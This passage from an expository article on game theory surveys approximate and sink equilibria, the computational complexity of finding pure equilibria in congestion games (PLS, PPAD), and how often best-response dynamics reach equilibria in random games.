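When a player of weight w joins others of total weight L on a resource, the potential rises by aw(L² + Lw + w²). The player's weight times their cost there is aw(L² + 2Lw + w²). The rise in potential is between 3/4 and 1 times this amount. So a player who cuts their cost by a factor of more than 4/3 always lowers the potential, though smaller improvements may raise it. If players move only for gains of that size, play ends at a 4/3-approximate equilibrium. The factor approaches 1 as each player's weight becomes small relative to the total weight of the others on each resource.

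According to *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020), Hansknecht and colleagues found two-player games with polynomial costs in which, at every pure outcome, some player can cut their cost by a factor of about 1.153, so no exact pure equilibrium exists. For general cost functions, *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) reports that a game with n players is known to have an n-approximate equilibrium. This guarantee is weak when there are many players, and it cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

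### Sink equilibria

In every finite game, play by improvement moves eventually stays within some part of the improvement graph, even if it never stops at a single profile. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of profiles that improvement moves never leave and in which every profile can be reached from every other. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile.

Every finite game has a nonempty set of profiles that can all reach each other by improvement paths and that no improving move leaves. To prove this, let T(s) be the set of profiles that improvement paths from s can reach, including s itself. Since the game is finite, we can choose s so that T(s) is as small as possible. If t is in T(s), then s can reach everything t can, so T(t) lies inside T(s). T(t) can't be smaller than T(s), so the two sets are equal and t can reach s. All the profiles in T(s) can therefore reach each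 other, and no improving move leads out of the set.

Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced sink equilibria in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005), with a similar proof. Their definition uses the best-response graph, which can have extra sink equilibria, such as the four-profile cycle in the Inner Diamond.

A game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 shows what a larger sink equilibrium looks like. These payoffs produce its graph:

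| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In each of the six profiles that pay 2 and 1, the player with 1 has exactly one improvement move and the other player has none. The moves form the cycle

(1, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 1) → (1, 1).

In the three profiles where both players get 0, each player can improve by switching to either of their other strategies, and each such switch leads into the cycle. No improvement move leads to these profiles, since nobody gains by moving to a payoff of 0. The six-profile cycle is therefore the only cycle and the only sink equilibrium. A two-by-two game without an equilibrium is always a cycle of four profiles, so every two-by-two part of Shapley's game has an equilibrium, although the whole game has none.

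Biggar and Shames prove that this is the smallest two-player graph with neither an equilibrium nor a cycle of four. With more players, the smallest such graph has eight profiles and comes from Jordan's game (1993), where three players sit in a circle and each wants to mismatch a neighbour. Milchtaich's game with weighted players has the same graph if we leave out the options with a payoff of −10. Six of its eight profiles form the sink equilibrium. The other two are all left and all right, and play that starts at either one leaves it at the first move.

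### Sink equilibria as a prediction

Shapley's game also has exactly one mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose each strategy with probability one third. Each player's expected payoff is 1, and with probability one third they end up at one of the three profiles where both get 0 and want to switch strategies. The sink equilibrium excludes those profiles, and players who spend equal time at each profile of the cycle average 1.5 each. So a set of profiles can be a sharper prediction than a single mixed equilibrium.

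If every available improvement always has some minimum chance of being the next move, play enters a sink equilibrium with probability one, by the same argument as for weakly acyclic games. By contrast, no simple process is known to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Biggar and Shames add evidence from other processes. Shapley showed that fictitious play ends up following the cycle in his game. In the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology where strategies spread if they do better than average, every attractor contains a sink equilibrium.

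The two predictions can differ greatly. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, each of n players can earn 1 by acting responsibly. Whatever the others do, a player also has some irresponsible strategy that makes them the sole winner and earns them 2, while any other irresponsible player gets 0. Best responses therefore lead everyone to act irresponsibly, after which the payoffs always total 2. In any mixed equilibrium the expected total is at least n, because each player can be sure of 1 by acting responsibly. With ten players, the total is 2 under best responses and at least 10 in a mixed equilibrium, while the maximum is 11.

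That example depends heavily on the assumption that players are short-sighted. Goemans and colleagues call this assumption very restrictive and often unrealistic, because it leaves out planning ahead and simultaneous moves. A player who saw that each win lasted only until the next player's move might prefer the safe payoff of 1.

A sink equilibrium may also include strategies that no sensible player would keep using. In this game, column Z always pays the column player less than column Y:

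| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

But at (A, X), the column player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by moving to Z, and play can then continue through (B, Z) and back to (A, X). All six profiles form one sink equilibrium, which therefore rules out none of them. Biggar and Shames give a graph with the same property, and point out that fictitious play and the replicator dynamic both eliminate such strategies in the long run.

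The graph also does not determine how often each profile occurs. If a game has several sink equilibria, which one play enters can depend on the starting profile and the probability of each move. Inside a sink equilibrium with branching paths, these probabilities determine how much time play spends at each profile.

Finally, some processes settle outside every sink equilibrium. Biggar and Shames cite a game by Foster and Young in which each player has nine strategies and every profile has an improvement path to a pure equilibrium. From some starting points, fictitious play in this game follows a cycle of 18 profiles forever, although improvement moves lead out of the cycle.

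## How long can the process take, and how hard is it to find the promised equilibrium?

In a game without improvement cycles, play never repeats a profile, so the number of moves is at most one less than the number of profiles. For a hundred players with two strategies each, that limit is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 moves, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion moves per second.

Running time hardly matters for small games. When two players have n strategies each, *Complexity of Computing Equilibria* (Katz-Bassett, 2005) notes that one can check all n² cells of the payoff table. For a hundred drivers, the table would be too large to write out. But if they use 200 roads, their costs can be described by listing 100 possible delays for each road, or 20,000 numbers in total. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) therefore studies games with many players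 whose payoffs follow from a short description like this one. A method counts as fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description.

### When the potential can fall only so often

If the costs in a congestion game are whole numbers, every improvement lowers Rosenthal's function Φ by at least 1. In the game with four drivers and two roads, Φ is always between 28 and 40, so no improvement path has more than 12 moves. More generally, if costs are whole numbers from 0 to C and each of n players uses at most L resources, Φ is a sum of at most nL costs, so play stops within nLC moves. For 100 drivers who each use at most ten roads, with delays of up to 60 minutes, the limit is 60,000 moves.

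The limit is useful only if the costs are small. A 30-digit cost takes up little space in the description, but it could allow Φ to fall 10³⁰ times.

If each player uses just one resource, the size of the costs doesn't affect how long the process can take. Hoefer explains why in the lecture slides *Pure Nash Equilibria*, using an example with three players who each choose one of three servers.

| Server | Cost with one, two and three users | Ranks of these costs |
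|---|---|---|
| **a** | 20, 30, 50 | 4, 5, 6 |
| **b** | 30, 70, 90 | 5, 7, 8 |
| **c** | 15, 16, 17 | 1, 2, 3 |

The rank of a cost is its position among the eight different costs, from 15 up to 90. A player who considers switching compares only two costs, and their ranks are in the same order, so every improvement lowers the rank of the mover's cost by at least 1. Φ computed from the ranks has a maximum of 20, when everybody uses server b, and a minimum of 6, when everybody uses server c. So play stops within 14 moves. The original costs would give a limit of 142 moves.

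With n players and m resources there are at most nm different costs, so no rank is above nm. Φ is the sum of n ranks, so play stops within n²m moves. For 100 players and ten resources, this is 100,000 moves. The limit applies to every improvement path, whereas Milchtaich's theorem for player-specific payoffs only guarantees that some path is short.

*On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extends the ranking argument to players who use several resources, provided that each player's possible sets of resources are the bases of a matroid. Best responses then stop within n²m·k moves, where k is the largest number of resources any player uses. The proof splits a best response into swaps of one resource for another. The new resource never costs more than the old one, and in at least one swap it costs less, so the sum of the ranks falls.

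This argument works only for best responses. Suppose a player may use any two of four resources, which would cost them 1, 4, 5 and 10. Switching from the resources that cost 1 and 10 to those that cost 4 and 5 lowers the player's total cost from 11 to 9 but leaves the sum of the ranks at 5. The best response, taking the resources that cost 1 and 4, lowers the sum to 3.

A potential that isn't always a whole number can also give a low limit on the number of moves, if every improvement raises it by enough. Alimi and colleagues prove such a limit for games like the one with bakers and millers. Their potential lies between 0 and n log q, for n players of q types. A move raises it by the logarithm of the ratio between two fractions, whose numerators and denominators are whole numbers up to n. If two such fractions differ, the larger is at least 1 + 1/n² times the smaller, so each move raises the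 potential by at least about 1/n². The number of moves is therefore at most on the order of n³ log q. For the 18 bakers and millers at two locations, this gives a limit of about 4,000 moves in a game with 262,144 profiles.

### A game that counts in binary

Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking show that for any family of strategy sets that lacks the matroid property after removing every set that contains another, one can choose how the players' resources overlap so that the resulting congestion game has an exponentially long best-response path. Their proof builds a game in which the players count in binary.

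Each binary digit has a *bit player*, whose two strategies stand for 0 and 1, and a *reset player*. All digits start at 0.

1. To change a digit from 0 to 1, its reset player switches strategy first, which makes it worthwhile for the bit player to switch to 1.
2. While the reset player is on the new strategy, the bit players of all the lower digits do best by returning to 0.
3. The reset player then gains by switching back, and the lower digits can start counting again.

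The process works like a binary odometer, where going from 0111 to 1000 sets one digit and clears the ones below it. With 20 digits, the players count past a million before they stop. Some extra players relay the reset player's choice to the lower digits, but the total number of players grows only with the square of the number of digits.

Each player in the counter chooses either between two single resources or between one resource and a pair of others. Any family without the matroid property contains a choice of the second kind under suitable costs for the remaining resources.

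Ignoring small gains doesn't shorten play here, because the costs can be set so that every move at least halves the mover's cost, or cuts it by any larger factor. Some other order of moves might still end play sooner, so the counter doesn't prove that every order takes a long time.

### Finding a point with no way out

Even if players take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium, another method might compute one quickly. Computer scientists study whether this is possible using a class of problems called PLS, for *polynomial local search*, which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988.

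A problem in PLS has a set of candidate solutions, each with a whole-number value and a set of neighbours. The task is to find a candidate that has no neighbour with a lower value. There must be fast procedures for finding a first candidate, for computing any candidate's value, and for finding a neighbour with a lower value or reporting that there is none.

We can draw the candidates as points, with an arrow from each one to every neighbour that has a lower objective value. This finite graph has no cycles, because the objective falls along every arrow, so some point has no outgoing arrows. But the graph may have exponentially many points, and the fast procedures let us examine only the area around one point at a time. Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game has this form, with profiles as candidates and Φ as the objective.

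Requiring the third procedure may exclude some games from PLS. In the market sharing games that Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also study, each player spends a budget on a choice of markets. Finding a best response can then mean solving a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so these games belong to PLS only if the costs of the markets are small enough or P = NP.

A problem is *PLS-complete* if every problem in PLS can be translated into it so that a solution of the translated problem quickly yields a solution of the original. A fast method for one PLS-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PLS. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

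PLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. As *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes, Johnson and colleagues showed that no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which few researchers expect. This is because a problem in PLS always has a solution. If such a problem were NP-hard, we could translate any logical formula into it and use a solution to tell whether the formula can be true. When the formula can't be true, the solution would be a short proof of that. NP = coNP means that every formula that can't be true has such a proof.

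Nash's theorem about mixed equilibria leads to a different class, PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Here too the graph may have exponentially many points, but each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. Given a point with an arrow out and none in, the task is to find another end of a path. The path from the given point must end somewhere, because returning to an earlier point would give that point a second arrow in, or give the starting point its first. This proof doesn't need a potential that falls along the path.

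When Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar wrote in 2004, nobody knew whether finding a mixed equilibrium was PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that it is for games with four or more players, and Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

### Splitting a group in two

Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that it is PLS-complete to split the points of a weighted graph into two sides so that no single point can increase the total weight of the edges between the sides by switching sides. Hoefer describes this problem as a game and then turns it into a congestion game.

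Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, each choose the left room or the right room. A and B dislike each other with weight 2, B and C with weight 3, C and D with weight 2, and D and A with weight 3. Each person's cost is the total weight of their dislikes for people in the same room.

If everybody starts on the left, each has a cost of 5. Suppose A moves to the right, which lowers A's cost to 0. If C then moves too, C's cost falls from 5 to 0, and nobody shares a room with a person they dislike. But B could move instead of C, lowering B's cost from 3 to 2. A and B are then on the right, and C and D are on the left. Each player has a cost of 2 and would have a cost of 3 in the other room, so play stops. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but either split is a valid solution to the PLS problem.

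The translation into a congestion game takes three steps.

1. For every two people who dislike each other, with weight w, create a left resource and a right resource. Each costs 0 for one user and w each for two.
2. A person who chooses the left room uses the left resources of all the pairs they belong to. A person who chooses the right room uses the right ones.
3. A resource costs w exactly when both members of its pair are in that room, so every player has the same cost as in the game with the two rooms.

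The equilibria of the congestion game are therefore exactly the splits in which no player wants to switch sides. A fast method for finding equilibria in congestion games would find these splits, and so could be used to solve every problem in PLS quickly.

Φ is the total weight of the dislikes between people in the same room. In the example it starts at 10, so play lasts at most ten moves. If all weights are 1, there are at most as many moves as pairs of people. The difficult cases therefore need weights with many digits.

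*Compensation Design* (2026) uses this translation to prove that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete in a game where each agent only decides whether to take part. The length of improvement paths in this game can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### Which congestion games are hard

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar were the first to prove that finding an equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete. They started from a similar problem about groups of three, where a resource costs nothing until all three members use it. They also proved PLS-completeness for games in which all players have the same strategies, and for road networks where drivers have different starting points and destinations.

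Road networks are harder, because a player may combine streets into unintended routes that the translation doesn't account for. The original proof for networks is very complicated, but Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking found a much simpler one based on the graph-splitting problem. They use a square grid of streets that run only right and down. Player i travels from the left end of row i to the bottom of column i. Streets in lower rows take longer, so the fastest route runs along row i to column i and then straight down. The routes of any two players cross at exactly one junction, where the delay is 0 if one player uses it and w if both do, with w being the weight of their dislike.

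Each player also has a private direct road. It costs as much as the grid route would if half of the people the player dislikes, by weight, were using the grid. A player therefore prefers the grid exactly when the people they dislike have less total weight there than on their private roads, which is the same as choosing the better of two rooms. According to *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023), the problem remains PLS-complete when costs are linear.

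When all n drivers share a starting point and destination, and delays never fall as traffic grows, one can find an equilibrium quickly. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar replace each road with n one-car lanes, where the k-th lane has the delay the road would have with k users. They then find the way to send n cars through the network with the least total delay, a standard problem with fast algorithms. Since the fastest lanes of each road fill first, the total delay equals Φ, so the solution minimizes Φ and is an equilibrium.

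For the four drivers, the lanes of road A have costs 3, 6, 9 and 12, and each lane of road B has cost 10. The four lowest costs are 3, 6, 9 and 10, so three drivers take road A, one takes road B, and Φ reaches its minimum of 28.

Players who all share a starting point and destination may still take exponentially long to find an equilibrium by themselves. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking take a network where players have different starting points and destinations. They add a common starting point with a link to each old one, and a common destination with a link from each old one. Each new link has no delay for one user and a very large delay for two. If the players start on separate new links, nobody ever joins another player's new link, so play continues as in the original network. From some profiles of the original network, every best-response path is exponentially long, so the same is true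 in the new network.

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that many translations between PLS problems are *tight*, which means that they preserve the length of long paths as well as the solutions. Long paths like these follow from tightness, which proves without unproved assumptions that improvement moves can take exponentially long. But the claim that no other method is fast depends on the unproved assumption that PLS contains problems without fast solutions.

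Because of tightness, finding an equilibrium that players could reach from a particular profile is also PSPACE-complete, as Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar prove for the congestion games they showed to be PLS-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are much harder than those in PLS. Computing some equilibrium by a clever method may therefore reveal little about where play will end.

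Conversely, every problem in PLS has a family of potential games whose equilibria are exactly the problem's solutions. So if all we know about a game is that it has a potential we can compute quickly, finding an equilibrium can be as hard as any problem in PLS.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Accepting a ρ-approximate equilibrium, as in games with weighted players, can avoid long paths in some games. Chien and Sinclair proved this for symmetric congestion games, where all players have the same strategies. Under mild conditions on how costs grow, players in these games reach an approximate equilibrium quickly if they move only when that cuts their cost by more than a fixed percentage.

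This result depends on symmetry. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable ρ > 1. They also found games in which some profiles are exponentially many moves away from any such equilibrium if each move must cut the mover's cost by a factor of ρ. This holds even when one more user can't raise a resource's cost by much.

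This does not contradict an earlier result of Orlin, Punnen and Schulz, who showed that one can quickly find an approximate solution to any problem in PLS. Their result measures the approximation by the cost of the whole profile, which is Φ here. If Φ is a million and one player could cut their cost from 2 to 1, the move would halve that player's cost but lower Φ by only a millionth of its value.

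The games of Skopalik and Vöcking need costs that rise steeply. If costs are linear, *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* gives a polynomial-time method for finding a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium, for any ε > 0. Caragiannis and colleagues extended the method to weighted players, with a factor slightly above 2.62 for linear costs. Players move in phases, so that those active in the same phase have costs of roughly similar size and later phases barely disturb earlier ones. For polynomial costs of a fixed degree, they also show that a short sequence of best responses leads from every profile to an approximate equilibrium, with a factor that depends only on the degree. If costs can include negative constants, however, the problem becomes PLS-complete again for every factor.

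The difficult games may also be rare. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* calls them "fragile" and shows that, with random noise added to the costs, players who move only for gains above a fixed percentage reach an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial expected number of moves.

### Letting the players randomise

A pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which every player chooses one strategy with certainty. So finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, pure or mixed, can't be harder than finding a pure one, and it might be easier. The problem of finding any equilibrium belongs to PLS because of Rosenthal's function, and to PPAD because of Nash's theorem. Researchers generally believe that neither class contains the other, so the problem is unlikely to be complete for either.

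*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium, possibly mixed, in a congestion game is complete for the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. The problem is as hard as finding, to extremely high precision, a point where a smooth function on a square has no direction of improvement. In the construction, players choose the binary digits of the point's coordinates. Moving up one step from 0111 to 1000 requires all four digit players to switch at once. Since a player moving alone might make things worse, play could stop at the wrong point. The construction therefore includes a player who can override a run of final digits and so make the whole step alone.

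Their proof uses interactions between five players at a time and doesn't cover road networks. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) settled both remaining cases. They proved the same completeness for road networks in which each road's delay is proportional to its traffic. They also proved it for games where each player has two strategies and earns the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, in each of which both players receive the same payoff.

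When players interact only in pairs, a proof also has to deal with the pure equilibria, which always exist. The original problem may have no solution that corresponds directly to a pure profile, so the new game needs a second way to encode solutions. Anagnostides and colleagues build a local search problem like graph splitting into the game. If certain players choose pure strategies, their choices solve the local search problem, which yields a solution to the original problem. If any of them randomises, the probabilities chosen by other players yield a solution to the original problem directly. The step from these games to road networks adapts the grid of Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking.

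### Checking a game for cycles

With a full payoff table, checking for improvement cycles is easy. The procedure repeatedly deletes every profile that has no improvement move to a remaining profile. If this deletes all the profiles, the game has no cycle. Otherwise, every remaining profile has an improvement move to another remaining one, so by the counting argument there is a cycle among them. A game with three players and four strategies each has 64 profiles and at most 288 improvement moves, and the procedure examines each move only once or twice.

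Checking weak acyclicity is about as easy. The algorithm marks the equilibria, then keeps marking profiles that have an improvement move to a marked one until it can add no more. The game is weakly acyclic exactly when this marks every profile.

Neither procedure is practical for a game with a short description and an enormous table. *A Sufficient Condition for Weakly Acyclic games with Applications* (Zhao and Chai, 2024) reports that Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that checking weak acyclicity is PSPACE-complete for such games. Following an improvement path takes little memory, because one needs to remember only the current profile, but the path may be exponentially long and there may be exponentially many profiles to start from.

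Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira therefore asked for conditions that guarantee weak acyclicity and are easy to check. Zhao and Chai propose a condition in which two profiles are comparable if improvement moves lead from one to the other. Every chain of comparable profiles must lead to a profile outside the chain's cycles. In a finite game without ties, the condition is equivalent to weak acyclicity, so it doesn't make the check easier. It is more useful for infinite games, where Zhao and Chai connect it to known conditions for the existence of an equilibrium.

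*Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games* proves that deciding whether a game with a short description has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even under severe restrictions, and that the same question for strong equilibria is harder still under standard assumptions. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for games where each player picks a colour and earns one point for every neighbour with an arrow to them who picks the same colour. With only two colours, these games always have an equilibrium, and some improvement path of at most 2n moves reaches one from any profile, although other paths may cycle.

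## How often does the process reach an equilibrium in games drawn at random?

Hardness results concern worst-case games. To study typical games, one can draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Ties then have probability zero, and each of a player's strategies is equally likely to be the best response to any given choices by the other players. Best responses depend only on how each player's payoffs rank, so every continuous distribution gives the same results.

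### The number of equilibria

A player with mᵢ strategies is playing a best response at a given profile with probability 1/mᵢ, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/M, where M is the number of profiles. The expected number of equilibria is therefore M × 1/M = 1, whatever the size of the game.

In a two-by-two game, the sixteen ways of drawing the arrows are equally likely. Two are rings with no equilibrium, twelve have one equilibrium and two have two, so 87.5% of these games have at least one. In a large game, each of the M profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/M, almost independently of the others. The probability that none is an equilibrium is therefore about (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, which is close to 1/e. The number of equilibria approximately follows the Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of k equilibria is about 1/(e·k!). About 37% of large games have none,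 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more.

The independence is only approximate, because two profiles that differ in one player's strategy can't both be equilibria. Such pairs are a tiny share of all pairs, though. With two players and ten strategies each, 67% of games have an equilibrium, already close to the limit of 63%. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) traces the limit to work on two-player games by Goldberg, Goldman and Newman in 1968, and the Poisson distribution to Powers in 1990.

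Other ways of drawing payoffs give very different numbers of equilibria. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) lists the expected number for several kinds of two-player game. With ten strategies each, it is about 5.3 if both players always receive the same payoff, and about 0.0001 if the game is zero-sum. Ties also add equilibria. If two payoffs coincide with probability α, Amiet and colleagues show that a game with N players and two strategies each has about (1 + α)ᴺ equilibria. For 20 players whose payoffs are −1 or 1 with equal chances, that is more than 3,000.

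### Whether play gets there

The next table gives the probability that play from a random profile reaches an equilibrium if the game has one. The values are limits for large games without ties.

| Players | Strategies each | Moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Many | Best responses, any order | 0 |
| Two | Many | Any improvement, chosen at random | 1 |
| Three | Many | Best responses, random order | About 0.995 |
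| Many | Any number | Best responses, random order | 1 |
| Many | Any number | Best responses, fixed order | 0 |

### Two players with many strategies

Suppose two players, each with m strategies, take turns playing best responses. Each strategy has exactly one best response, so play repeats itself once a player chooses a strategy they have already used. Play has reached an equilibrium if that is their current strategy, and a cycle if it is an earlier one.

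After t moves, each player has used about t/2 strategies. The next response is the mover's present strategy with probability 1/m and one of their earlier ones with probability about t/2m. The chance of an equilibrium stays the same from move to move, while the chance of a cycle grows. Play avoids both for t moves with probability about e^(−t²/4m), and adding up 1/m times this probability over all t gives

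√(π/m).

Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, derive this limit from an exact formula. The probability of reaching an equilibrium is about 18% when each player has 100 strategies and under 2% when each has 10,000. With two players, the order of moves doesn't affect this probability, because a player who moves twice in a row is already playing a best response the second time.

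These games have few cycles, but some are long. Karelas and colleagues show that the number of cycles in which each player uses ℓ strategies approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ. An equilibrium is a cycle with ℓ = 1. With n strategies per player, the expected total number of cycles is about ½ log n, and the longest cycle uses on the order of √n strategies of each player. With a million strategies each, a game has about seven cycles on average, counting equilibria, and the longest uses roughly a thousand strategies of each player. Play can enter a longer cycle from more strategies, so an equilibrium usually attracts only a small share of starting profiles.

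By the same result, the probability that a large game has no cycle with ℓ = 2 is e^(−1/2), or about 61%. If we treat the numbers of cycles of different lengths as independent, the probability of having none from ℓ = 2 to ℓ = 10 is e^(−(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)), or about 15%. Larger games allow longer cycles, so the sum in the exponent grows without limit and the probability that a game is acyclic tends to zero.

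Players who accept any improvement, not just the best one, almost always escape the cycles that trap best-response players. Best responses can cycle through a two-by-two block of the payoff table only when each of the four moves around it is a best response. A random game with 100 strategies per player has 0.49 such cycles on average. To trap players who accept any improvement, the block must also contain the column player's two highest payoffs in each of its rows and the row player's two highest in each of its columns. The expected number of such blocks per game is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

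If the game has an equilibrium, large traps are unlikely for a different reason. If the row player would gain by switching from a profile in the trap to the equilibrium row, the column player could then move to the equilibrium, so play could leave the trap. The row player must therefore prefer every profile in the trap to the equilibrium row in the same column, and each such preference has only an even chance. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, use these ideas to prove that random improvements reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1, if there is one.

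Whether best responses fail to reach an equilibrium also depends on the payoffs being independent. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022) considers games in which the two players' payoffs at a profile coincide with probability p. For any p above zero, best responses reach an equilibrium with high probability in large games. These games have many more equilibria than games with independent payoffs, at least about pm/2 on average.

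### What a third player changes

Working backwards from an equilibrium shows why two players are a special case. A line is the set of profiles that one player can choose among when everyone else's strategies are fixed. With n players, n lines pass through the equilibrium, and every other profile on them leads to it in one best response. If each player has k strategies, each of these profiles has probability 1/k of being the moving player's best choice on each of its other n − 1 lines. When it is, every profile on that line can also reach the equilibrium. Since a line has k − 1 other profiles, it leads back to about n − 1 further lines on average, which is only about one when n = 2.

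The lines grow like a family tree in which each parent has n − 1 children on average. With two players, each parent has one child on average, and the tree is certain to die out. With three players the average is two, and a tree dies out with probability about 20%. Three trees start from each equilibrium, so all three die out with probability 0.2³, or about 0.8%.

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* proves that this picture is right in the limit of many strategies. An equilibrium whose trees survive can be reached from every profile that is not itself an equilibrium. The paper calls a game *connected* if it has at least one equilibrium and this holds for all of them. Among games with an equilibrium, the connected share tends to zero for two players, 98.7% for three and 99.998% for four.

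Play can still reach an equilibrium in a game that isn't connected, since one equilibrium within reach is enough. By the same theorem, all the equilibria are nearly isolated in about 0.5% of the three-player games that have any. Based on simulations, Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that best responses in random order almost always reach an equilibrium in large games with more than two players. For three players with many strategies, the conjecture is therefore off by about half a percentage point, which they could easily have missed in their simulations.

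### Many players, many cycles and few traps

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proves that among games with n players and at least one equilibrium, the share that are not connected is at most e^(−cn), for some constant c > 0. The theorem requires that no player has more than about √(n/log n) strategies. Together with the later paper on many strategies, it implies that the connected share of these games tends to 1 as the number of players grows, however many strategies each player has.

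Their proof calls a profile good if it is the best profile on roughly the expected number of its lines, so many arrows lead into it and many out. Almost all profiles are good, and with high probability all the good ones can reach each other. Every profile with an arrow out can then reach a good profile. An equilibrium has arrows coming in along all its lines, so some good profile can reach it.

Cycles are common in these games, but play can usually leave them. With ten players and two strategies each, there are 11,520 ways to choose two players and fix the strategies of the other eight. Each gives a two-by-two game that has probability 1/8 of being a four-move cycle like Matching Pennies, so the full game has 1,440 such cycles on average. Each of the four profiles in a cycle also has eight arrows connecting it to profiles outside, one for each of the other players. Play is trapped only if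 all 32 arrows point into the cycle, which has probability 1 in 4.3 billion. The expected number of four-move cycles that trap play is therefore about three in ten million.

A similar calculation bounds the probability that the game has no cycle at all. The ten players can be divided into five pairs, each with 256 two-by-two games. No two of these 1,280 games share an arrow, so they are independent, and the probability that none is a ring is (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁴. Johnston and colleagues prove that, among n-player games with an equilibrium, the share with no cycle is at most e^(−cn2ⁿ) for some c > 0, whatever the numbers of strategies.

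So almost none of these games have a potential function, yet random play reaches an equilibrium in almost every game that has one. Play usually converges because each cycle has many ways out, so a proof that no cycle exists can't explain the convergence. Johnston and colleagues also point out that congestion games are vanishingly rare when all games are counted equally, although they are the right model for traffic and similar problems. We can therefore learn little from the results for random games about the games for which people have found potentials.

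They also don't show how quickly the process reaches an equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues expect best-response dynamics to take exponentially long in these games when each player updates with some fixed probability in each period.

Ties do not change the main conclusion for many players with two strategies each. Amiet and colleagues proved that best responses in random order reach an equilibrium when the probability of a tie is positive but below about 0.68. In *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (2024), Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong proved that such processes, and many others that move between neighbouring profiles, will with high probability reach an equilibrium before any trap. However, if the probability of a tie is one half or more, some equilibria may be unreachable from a given starting profile.

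### Taking turns in a fixed order

Best responses almost never succeed in large random games if the players move in the same order in every lap. Let q be the number of profiles divided by the largest number of strategies that any player has. This is the smallest number of combinations of the others' choices that a player can face. Heinrich and colleagues prove that play reaches an equilibrium with probability between

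1/(4√(nq)) and 6n√(log q)/√q.

For 40 players with two strategies each, the upper limit is below 0.2%.

The proof again depends on how soon play repeats itself. When players move in a fixed order, a player who faces the same combination of the others' actions as before gives the same response, and play repeats from there. This is likely to happen after something like √q laps, or n√q moves. Each new move has only about a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the total chance is around n/√q. In random order, returning to an earlier profile need not trap play in a cycle, because a different player may move next.

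Heinrich and colleagues also simulate three players who repeat a list of turns that includes some random entries. Longer lists lead to an equilibrium more often, but when play reaches one, it takes more steps on average.

### No simple rule works in every game

Even if a rule works in almost every random game, it may fail in some games that have an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, prove that every rule of a certain simple kind must fail somewhere. The players see everyone's choices and may all move at once, and they may choose at random. Their rule has to meet three conditions:

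- It is *uncoupled*: how a player moves may depend on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs.
- It has a memory of one period: a player's next choice depends only on the current profile.
- It is *stationary*: the choice does not depend on the date.

No such rule makes play settle with probability one at a pure equilibrium in every game that has such an equilibrium. The proof first shows that a player must keep their current strategy if it is their only best response.

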